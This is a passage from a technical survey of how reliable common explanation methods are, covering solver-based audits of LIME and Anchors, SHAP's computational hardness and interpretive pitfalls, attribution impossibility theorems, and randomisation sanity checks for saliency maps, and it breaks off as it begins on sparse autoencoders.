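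The check took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per record on four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds on *german*, while Anchors took 0.10 to 0.39 seconds to produce its rule. With models of this size, a user could check every explanation and see a counterexample when there is one. Ignatiev and colleagues recommend their tool for auditing small and medium-sized models, and expect its use on larger models to be limited because guaranteed explanations are hard to compute.

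### High precision instead of certainty

Anchors is easier to defend than LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that where an anchor holds, the prediction is "(almost) always the same", and they formally required only a precision of at least τ. The audit, however, counts a rule as wrong if it has even one exception in a billion inputs. In the version of the loan example where most applicants have collateral and a guarantor, "income, therefore approve" has a precision of 0.99 but would still count as wrong. So the 99.7% for *german* does not mean that anchors for that dataset mislead people 99.7% of the time.

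Marques-Silva responds by quoting another sentence from the Anchors paper, according to which an anchor fixes the prediction locally no matter how the other features change. This describes a sufficient reason, and he argues that anyone who makes such a claim should expect others to test it. The paper also contains the weaker statement, however, and its formula matches that one. The audit therefore refutes the reading of anchors as sufficient reasons, which the designers encouraged but did not build into the method. It does not settle whether anchors are as precise as intended.

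Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured the precision directly. They worked with binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1, which makes it possible to translate the whole network into a logical formula. They trained one network with about 25 neurons per layer on each of *adult*, *lending* and *recidivism*. Even for such small networks, the formulas had up to 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. The precision of an anchor A is then a ratio of two counts:

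(number of valid inputs that satisfy A and get the predicted class) / (number of valid inputs that satisfy A).

They estimated these counts with an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many assignments satisfy a formula, once over all combinations of feature values and once over inputs close to the instance. They concluded that the quality of anchors "can vary wildly", with fairly accurate anchors on some datasets and rather inaccurate ones on others. This finding is serious for Anchors because it is the one well-known method that reports a precision with each explanation, and users cannot tell from that figure which kind of dataset they have.

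With the settings that Narodytska and colleagues chose, however, the program guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with 80% confidence. A ratio of two such counts could be off by a factor of 3.24, so a true precision of 0.95 could come out as 0.29. They relied instead on earlier tests of the program, in which the observed error was about 4%, and on their own preliminary experiments. That is sensible, but like users of Anchors, they were trusting past results rather than a guarantee.

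The counts also give every valid input equal weight, whereas Anchors samples from real records, so the two precision figures can differ without either being wrong. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) addresses this objection by running Anchors with both data-based and uniform samples, each time at the default threshold of 0.95. Anchors failed to give precise and succinct explanations in either setting, so the mismatch between distributions can't fully explain the failures. Its rules also often included features that the decision tree had not tested to reach its prediction. These features are unnecessary, like hair and teeth in the viper rule, because the tests along the tree's path already suffice for the prediction.

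*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) reports a similar failure on black-and-white images of handwritten 3s and 5s. It used a generative model of such images to draw samples that satisfied each anchor. Anchors had aimed for a precision of 0.95, but the precision on these samples was much lower, and the paper calls the anchors "quite overconfident". The exceptions came from a model of plausible digits, so they are harder to dismiss than exceptions among arbitrary pixel patterns.

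These findings seem to conflict with the results of Anchors' designers, whose simulated users were right at least 93.4% of the time when they applied anchors to unseen records. Most likely, an anchor's stated precision is roughly accurate for records like those the method sampled and unreliable for others. An anchor from last year's loan applications may therefore work well until the applicants change.

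### Leaving out impossible inputs

The solver in the 2019 audit could use any combination of feature values as a counterexample, including combinations that never occur, such as a husband who has never married. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the audit, excluding most of these impossible combinations.

They first extracted rules about the features from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". They kept only rules without exceptions in the training data, and on held-out data the average rule was about 99% accurate. A counterexample now counted only if it obeyed all the rules. They tested explanations on 62 datasets, made from 24 public ones by dividing numerical features into intervals in different ways. They tested decision lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules, as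 well as boosted trees and binarised networks. The table gives the average share of explanations with no counterexample, first with all inputs allowed and then with only those that obey the rules.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1% → 31.1% | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% |
| Anchors | 24.0% → 73.9% | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% |
| SHAP | 49.5% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% |

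Anchors improves the most when counterexamples must obey the extracted rules. On binarised networks, over nine in ten anchors had a counterexample when every input was allowed, but only three in ten had one that obeyed the rules. This suggests that the 2019 figures greatly overstate how often anchors fail on inputs that could occur. Even under the rules, 26% to 30% of anchors had counterexamples, and LIME failed on 39% to 69% of instances.

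SHAP's lead over Anchors may be partly due to how Yu and colleagues turned scores into sets. For both SHAP and LIME, they kept every feature whose score favoured the decision, instead of fixing the number of features as in 2019. This can produce long sets, and a longer set is more likely to suffice. It doesn't explain SHAP's lead over LIME, since both were treated the same way. For all three methods, the great majority of the explanations that passed contained unnecessary features, which made them much longer than they needed to be.

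A rule that holds for all past data can still be false. Suppose the bank's records contain nobody who has an income but neither collateral nor a guarantor. The extraction might then produce the rule "if there is income and no collateral, there is a guarantor". That rule would exclude (1,0,0) as impossible, so income alone would count as sufficient for approval until the first real applicant of this kind proved otherwise. Yu and colleagues extracted around 2,000 rules per dataset, so real inputs that break at least one of them may not be rare. The rules may also fail to exclude some impossible combinations, so the new figures could understate or overstate how often explanations are wrong. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that lists the rules an explanation depends on, so that someone who knows the subject can reject the bad ones.

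Someone can also build a model to mislead methods that rely on altered inputs, because some of those inputs resemble no real record.

### Two runs on the same instance

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same instance can give a different explanation, even when neither explanation is wrong. In the loan example, collateral and a guarantor have equal coefficients for applicant (1,1,1). If LIME may return only two features, chance variation in the sample decides which of them joins income. The bank could tell the same customer "income and collateral" after one run and "income and a guarantor" after another, and both would be sufficient reasons.

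In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) ran LIME twice on the same instances, using a boosted-tree model that detects network attacks from 18 traffic features. They found 0% consistency, meaning that the features' scores and rankings differed between the runs every time. SHAP and their own solver-based method gave identical results in both runs.

The 0% is probably less serious than it sounds, because two random samples will almost never produce exactly the same coefficients, and a ranking of 18 features changes whenever two unimportant ones swap places. Jemaa and colleagues do not report how often the top few features changed, which is what a user would care about.

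Jemaa and colleagues also compared the rankings with the solver's explanations, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. LIME averaged 0.18, with values from −0.70 to 0.72 on individual instances, and SHAP averaged 0.14. The comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage, because a solver-based explanation is a set and doesn't rank its members. Jemaa and colleagues gave all of its features rank 1 and all other features the next rank. A full ranking of 18 features cannot match these tied ranks perfectly, even if it puts every feature of the explanation at the top. The prediction may also have several sufficient reasons, and LIME may have found a different one from the solver. Checking with the solver whether LIME's top features suffice, as Ignatiev and colleagues did in 2019, would have been more informative.

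## What do Shapley-value attributions leave unproved?

SHAP has two advantages over LIME. It gave the same scores in both of Jemaa and colleagues' runs, and Lundberg and Lee proved that its way of dividing the credit is the only one with the three properties they wanted. But exact SHAP scores can take far too long to compute, so the software often returns estimates. Even an exact score may not answer the user's question, and faster computers would not solve that problem.

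### Dividing the credit for one loan

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In SHAP, the players are the features of one instance, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that instance and its average output. A value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when one fixes the features in S at the instance's values and draws the others from some distribution. With n features, the score of feature i is

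φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when i joins S. The first is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change that i makes when the features join one at a time in a random order.

For the loan applicant (1,1,1), with all eight inputs equally likely, the expected output is 3/8 when no feature is fixed. Fixing only income raises it to 3/4. Fixing collateral, a guarantor or both, but not income, raises it to 1/2. Fixing income and at least one of the others raises it to 1. The table shows what each feature adds in each of the six orders of fixing the features.

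| Order of joining | Income adds | Collateral adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, collateral, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, collateral | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Collateral, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Collateral, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Guarantor, income, collateral | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Guarantor, collateral, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

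Each row sums to 5/8, which is this applicant's output of 1 minus the average output of 3/8, so the three scores also sum to 5/8.

Like precision, the scores depend on the distribution. If collateral and a guarantor are each present with probability 0.9, collateral's score falls from 0.083 to about 0.003. If each is present with probability 0.1, it rises to 0.27. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but collateral is less informative about an applicant's chances where nearly everybody has either collateral or a guarantor.

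### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare three ways of supplying them in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Conditional SHAP averages the output over inputs that agree with the instance on S. Marginal SHAP, which they call interventional, draws the missing values independently of the fixed ones, so it can produce combinations that never occur. Baseline SHAP takes the missing values from a single reference input.

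The versions can disagree a lot. Suppose a model approves everyone with an adequate income and ignores everything else. In the bank's records, half the applicants have an adequate income and live in the north of the city, while the other half have neither property. An applicant with both gets these scores:

| Version | Income | Living in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
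| Baseline (no income, lives in the south) | 1 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses, because knowing where an applicant lives is enough to predict the decision. When features are independent, as in the loan example, the conditional and marginal scores are equal.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, assumes features are independent when it fills in missing values, so it estimates marginal scores. Their uniqueness theorem provides no basis for choosing between value functions.

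### Estimating the scores

Because the formula sums over every set of features, which is infeasible for long inputs, KernelSHAP replaces the sum with a regression. It picks a set of features, keeps them at the instance's values, fills in the others from background records and runs the model. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes this as a local linear fit, as in LIME, but with different weights. For M features, a set of size k gets the weight

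(M − 1) / [C(M,k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M,k) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, a regression over all the sets returns the Shapley values exactly. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the average output and the instance's output. With three features, the six other sets all have the same weight. With 15, a set of one feature counts 1,716 times as much as a set of seven, although there are far more sets of seven.

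In practice, KernelSHAP has to sample the sets as well as the background records, so its estimates lack formal guarantees. A simpler procedure for marginal scores gives a statistical guarantee. Each draw picks a random feature order and a random background record, and measures how the output changes when feature i switches to the instance's value. For a yes/no decision, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of 3,000 draws is within 0.05 of the exact score with 95% confidence. That would be precise enough to show that income matters in the loan example, but not to distinguish a score of 0.003 from zero.

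### When exact scores are feasible

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when features are independent, computing the SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. The easy direction is getting the average from the full set of scores, which add up to the model's output for the instance minus that average.

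For the other direction, we flip a coin for each feature, fixing the feature at the applicant's value on heads and drawing it as usual on tails. The model's expected output is then the average of v(S) over all sets S. But the coins only change each feature's probability, from 1/2 to 3/4 in the loan example, so the expected output is 3/4 × (1 − 1/16) = 45/64. This matches the average of the eight values of v. A biased coin gives more weight to larger or smaller sets. Repeating the calculation with enough different biases gives a system of linear equations, whose solution is the total of v over the sets of each size. The scores follow from such totals.

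Exact scores are therefore feasible for a decision tree, whose average output is a sum over its paths, and for a forest that averages its trees' numerical outputs. But Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, even when all inputs are equally likely. The difficulty comes from the curve that turns a weighted sum into a probability. For the weighted sum, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a bank could explain its applicants' points exactly but not their probabilities.

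Exact SHAP scores are also hard to compute for a forest whose trees vote on a class. A forest can encode a SAT problem so that it outputs 1 exactly when every clause is true. Its average output under uniform inputs then determines the number of satisfying assignments, so anyone who could compute exact SHAP scores for the forest could also count those assignments.

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found the same contrast for models that add up a separate function of each feature. If each feature has only a few possible values, computing the scores for the total takes polynomial time, but computing them for a pass/fail decision based on the total is #P-complete. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for that same decision takes only polynomial time, even though such a reason gives a stronger guarantee about the decision than the scores do.

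In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) identified two properties that make SHAP scores easy to compute for a logical circuit when features are independent. The inputs to an AND gate must depend on separate features, and the inputs to an OR gate must never both be true. The loan rule, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), violates the second condition because an applicant can have both collateral and a guarantor. The equivalent rule x1 AND (x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3)) satisfies both, so multiplying probabilities at each AND and adding them at each OR gives the correct average, 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8. If either property is missing, computing the scores is #P-hard in general.

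Arenas and colleagues also showed that approximation can be hard. They considered rules such as "income and collateral, or income and a guarantor", in which each alternative names at most two features that must be present. An efficient method can estimate the share of inputs accepted by such a rule to within any chosen percentage of the true value, but under widely believed assumptions, no efficient method can do this for SHAP scores. For rules without negation but with alternatives of any length, no efficient method can even decide reliably which of two features has the higher score. The sampling bound above still holds because it allows a fixed error of 0.05 rather than a percentage. The difficulty arises when scores are tiny or nearly equal.

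### Dependent features

Real features are rarely independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that conditional SHAP is then hard to compute even for a model that returns one of its inputs. If the distribution consists of past records, computing the average output takes one pass through the data, but computing the conditional scores is still #P-hard. They conclude that TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for tree-based models, can't be fixed to compute exact conditional scores in polynomial time. Marginal scores are easier to compute, and Marzouk and colleagues say TreeSHAP typically computes those.

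| Model | Independent features, conditional or marginal | Past records, conditional | Past records, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, forest that averages numbers | Polynomial | #P-hard | Polynomial |
| Forest that votes on a class | #P-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | #P-hard | #P-hard | Not polynomial unless P = NP |

Marzouk and colleagues extended the polynomial-time results for marginal scores to hidden Markov models, a family of distributions that can represent many kinds of dependence and includes independent features and past records as special cases.

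Even the baseline version, which doesn't average over inputs, is hard for voting forests. To prove this, Marzouk and colleagues add a switch feature to a forest that encodes a SAT problem, so that a clause's tree votes 1 only if the clause is true and the switch is on. Every feature is on in the instance and off in the baseline, so mixing the two produces every possible assignment. Turning on the switch changes the output exactly when the assignment makes all the clauses true, so the switch's score is positive if a satisfying assignment exists and zero otherwise. Just deciding whether a feature's score is zero is therefore NP-hard.

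Unless P equals NP, these worst-case results rule out a fast, exact, general-purpose SHAP program for voting forests or neural networks.

### Unrealistic applicants and duplicate columns

Marginal scores are faster to compute than conditional ones for many models, but they require the model's output on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider this a serious drawback in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In the example of the divided city, marginal SHAP would run the model on an applicant with an adequate income who lives in the south, although the records contain nobody like that. This is harmless in the example because the model ignores location. A more complex model might behave erratically on such inputs, and that would affect the explanation of an ordinary applicant.

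Kumar and colleagues also describe researchers who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

Conditional scores avoid unrealistic inputs, but they require estimating how every set of features relates to the rest. They also change when a feature is duplicated. Suppose a model approves applicants who have both income and collateral, and each is present with probability 1/2, independently. For an approved applicant, both features score 3/8. Now add a second column that always equals the collateral column. The model's decisions stay the same, but income's score rises to 5/12, two and a half times the 1/6 that each collateral column gets. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could differ in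 this way if one of them included a feature that duplicated a sensitive one.

The choice between the two versions has been called a catch-22, and researchers disagree about which behaviour is desirable. Some welcome credit for a feature the model doesn't use, because it can reveal a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Others find such credit paradoxical. Both views are reasonable, since an auditor looking for discrimination may care about proxies, while an engineer fixing a model wants to know which inputs it uses.

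### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Yu and colleagues found in an audit that some feature sets selected with SHAP were insufficient, but the cause might have been estimation error or how they turned scores into sets. Huang and Marques-Silva avoid both problems by computing exact scores for small functions.

One example, which Marques-Silva repeats in his paper on XAI myths, has four yes/no features. The model outputs 1 for the inputs 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, and 0 for the other ten. The instance to explain is 0011, so the prediction is 0. Fixing features 1 and 2 at 0 guarantees this prediction, because no input that starts with 00 gives 1. Fixing feature 2 at 0 and feature 4 at 1 also guarantees it. These are the only two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, and feature 3 appears in neither. With all inputs equally likely, the exact scores are as follows.

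| Feature | In a subset-minimal sufficient reason? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.125 |
| 2 | Yes | −0.333 |
| 3 | No | 0.083 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 |

Someone who ranked the features by the size of their scores would conclude that feature 3 matters more than feature 4. Feature 4 scores zero because its effects cancel out. If only feature 1 is fixed, fixing feature 4 raises the expected output from 1/8 to 1/4. If only feature 2 is fixed, fixing feature 4 lowers the expected output from 1/8 to 0. Its effects on two larger sets of fixed features cancel in the same way, and in every other case it makes no difference. Yet fixing features 2 and 4 together settles the prediction.

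*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists related failures, including non-zero scores for features that appear in no subset-minimal sufficient reason. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with misleading rankings exist for any number of variables. The proof doesn't establish how often such rankings occur in models that people train, and the paper leaves the distribution of these functions to later research.

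### Predicting what happens if a feature changes

People also use scores to answer questions about change, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't reliably answer such questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the instance's output minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

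Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, the baseline applicant earns nothing, and the bank's model uses only income. In model A, the probability of approval rises steadily from 0 at no income to 0.5 at $40,000, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 to 0.8 at $30,000, then falls, passing through 0.5 at $40,000. Completeness and linearity force the income score to be 0.5 in both cases. A small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, but you can't tell from the score alone which model the bank has.

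Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example. They show that, under two assumptions, for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart and any score, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that both receive that score. The first assumption is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and that the baseline distribution includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This excludes the loan rule, whose features are yes/no. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the instance with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

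The phrase "random guessing" has a precise meaning in the theorem. Suppose a user wants to detect models in which a higher income hurts. The sensitivity of a test is the probability that it raises the alarm for such a model, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent for a model in which a higher income helps. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model of each kind on which the test does worst. The theorem states that any test based only on the scores satisfies

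specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and raises the alarm with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which reaches this limit. The theorem therefore means that the scores aren't guaranteed to do better than such a guess. It doesn't mean that SHAP is right only half the time on the models people use.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten ordinary neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method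 did well on images.

The tabular results are more convincing than the image results. The image questions concerned single pixels, but the SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels to save time, so some failures may be due to this approximation. The tabular experiments also used estimates, from KernelSHAP with 500 sampled sets of features and 100 background records, so they tested the scores that users get, not exact Shapley values.

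Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. By the theorem, a score near zero is not enough to support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

The theorem requires a rich class of possible models, but the models that fool the user can be as simple as model B. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore understates the result by calling it unsurprising on the grounds that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. The paper also claims that attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

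Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and testing it directly by running the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether ten pixels that contain a watermark affect a model's output. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing the pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for questions about a few features.

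### Other scores and other questions

One response to Huang and Marques-Silva's examples is to keep Shapley's formula but change the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. A feature is irrelevant if it appears in no subset-minimal sufficient reason. Adding such a feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its score is always zero. In the four-feature example, feature 2 scores 2/3, features 1 and 4 score 1/6 each, and feature 3 scores 0. This corrects the ranking and removes the need for a distribution. But a set with a precision of 0.99 now has value 0, and computing v(S) requires deciding whether S is sufficient, which can be hard. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes another score, based on contrastive reasons, that also respects the distinction between relevant and irrelevant features. According to the paper,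 it should be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees.

A different correction for the duplicate-column problem averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second collateral column is just a consequence of the first, it gets no credit and the other scores return to their earlier values. Kumar and colleagues see a significant limitation here too, because the scores depend on how much the user knows about causes.

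A defender of SHAP could instead reply that attribution and sufficiency are different questions. The approved applicant (1,1,0) has no guarantor. Her income and collateral suffice for approval, so the missing guarantor is in no subset-minimal sufficient reason, yet its exact SHAP score is −1/12. The negative score correctly reflects a disadvantage, because knowing only that an applicant has no guarantor lowers the expected output from 3/8 to 1/4. But it would be wrong to tell this applicant that a guarantor would have changed the decision.

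This reply is mathematically correct, but accepting it means giving up the interpretations that make the scores attractive. Bassan and colleagues, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prefer sufficient and contrastive reasons because they directly identify what is enough for a prediction and what would change it. A SHAP score identifies neither, but labelling a chart of scores "feature importance" can lead people to assume that it identifies both. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. A linear model with independent features is one such setting, because each score comes directly from the feature's weight and value.

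## Do explanations change when the model is randomised?

Researchers usually draw a feature attribution for an image classifier as a saliency map, a picture in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph might look convincing even if it had little to do with the model. There is no correct map to compare it with, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested the methods by destroying what the model had learned and checking whether the maps changed.

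### From gradients to pictures

Let S(x) be the score that a network gives to one class, such as "bird", for an image x. The simplest saliency map is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which gives each pixel the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, typically black, to x. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the distance the pixel has moved:

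E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

These scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), one of the two properties that bring the method under Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. A program computes a gradient by sending a signal backwards from the output through the network's units. Many of these are ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal R through such a unit if the unit was active, meaning that its output was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive:

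signal passed back = R if the unit was active and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

For a network with two pixels and the score S = 2 × ReLU(x1) − 3 × ReLU(x2), the gradient at the input (1,1) is (2, −3). Integrated Gradients with baseline (0,0) gives the same two numbers, which add up to the score of −1. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 0), so its map omits the second pixel, even though that pixel lowers the score by more than the first raises it.

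Adebayo and colleagues also tested GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation. Another method, gradient × input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on the learned weights by replacing the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and drawing a new map after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a plain multi-layer network, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures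 of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

A separate experiment tested whether the maps depend on the training data by comparing each network's maps after training on the true labels with its maps after training on shuffled labels. Training on the shuffled labels continued until the network got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same as when the diagnoses are correct, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

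The similarity between maps was measured in four ways. Two used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The other two, the structural similarity index and a comparison of histograms of gradients, compare visible structure such as edges.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
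|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still highlights most of the digit |

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that explanations from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same when the model's weights were randomised. It concludes that these two methods fail the test and can't help anyone debug a model, while gradients and GradCAM pass.

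Integrated Gradients is harder to classify. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The attribution values therefore depend on the model, but a person looking at the picture could easily miss this.

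### Why the picture survives

The outline survives in Integrated Gradients because the method multiplies by the pixel values. For a linear model with score w · x and a black baseline, each pixel's score is its value times its weight. A black pixel has value zero, so it scores zero whatever its weight, and only the object's pixels can have nonzero scores. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are white and the rest black, and we draw two independent sets of random weights. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps is about 0.98, because both maps rank all the black pixels lowest. With the signs included, the correlation averages zero. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying images by random vectors, and found that the image dominated the result, especially when most of it was empty.

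*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that guided backpropagation and an older relative, DeconvNet, partially recover the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decisions. This would explain why their pictures are easier to read than those from plain gradients but depend less on the class being explained.

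A network with one hidden layer shows how the recovery can happen. Let unit i have input weights wᵢ and output weight vᵢ, so that S = Σ vᵢ × ReLU(wᵢ · x). The gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units, which are those with wᵢ · x > 0. If the weights are random, each active unit's wᵢ has a positive component along the image x and is random in every other direction, so the unit contributes a faint copy of the image multiplied by vᵢ, plus noise. In the ordinary gradient, vᵢ is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave the noise. Guided backpropagation drops the units with negative vᵢ, and the remaining copies add up to the image.

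Convolution can also make edges visible regardless of training. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and sums the results. A pixel's gradient depends only on the filter and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In an even patch of the image, these units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value, but at an edge only some are active, so the value differs. The gradient map then resembles the output of an edge detector, an image-processing method that uses no model. Maps from guided backpropagation looked strikingly similar to that output even for the trained Inception network.

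### Objections to the test

A map may stay the same because of the task. If each training image contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, since there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data, and repeated the test on images with more than one object. In one experiment, one network learned to name a shape and another to name a digit in the same images. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so both methods passed. According to the paper, such tests give no reason to prefer either one.

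This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that guided backpropagation has nothing to do with the network's decisions. One possible explanation is that the method redraws whatever part of the image gets through the network, and that training can stop the irrelevant object from getting through. The map might then correctly show which object mattered, but not which of its details did. However, the revised test used artificial images, and users of saliency maps usually care about the details.

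Another objection is that an unchanged map could correctly describe something the trained and random networks share, such as their architecture. Architecture can be useful even without training, since researchers have used untrained networks to remove noise from images and fill in missing parts. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map could reflect the architecture, but say that a method producing such maps suits only tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. That knowledge is not enough to explain why a particular network mistook a husky for a wolf.

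Whether a method passes can also depend on how similarity is measured, as it does for Integrated Gradients. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on a newer kind of image classifier and found more similarity under Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than under rank correlation. Neither measure has a set threshold below which a map counts as changed. I think the clear failures in the 2018 experiments still stand, since guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed on any of the measures, but in intermediate cases the result depends on the measure.

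### Maps that change too easily

Randomisation tests detect maps that change too little. Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al. found maps that change too much, and Adebayo et al. describe both papers as attacks that manipulate explanations in unintended ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which reviews such results, reports that small changes to an input can radically change its explanation. A method with this fault could easily pass a randomisation test.

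Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, reports that 84% of the practitioners they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In a separate online study, 86% of responses came from practitioners who either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement. The 84% is the share of practitioners who had ever encountered a disagreement, so it doesn't measure how often explanations conflict.

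Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy the same axioms but divide the credit for min(x1, x2) differently. Randomising the model won't help us choose between them, because both sets of scores depend on the model.

### Readable features in an untrained language model

Researchers have since applied the same test to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying the inside of language models. These models are usually transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a vector of numbers that every layer updates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rebuild such a vector x from a few items on a long list of directions:

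z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

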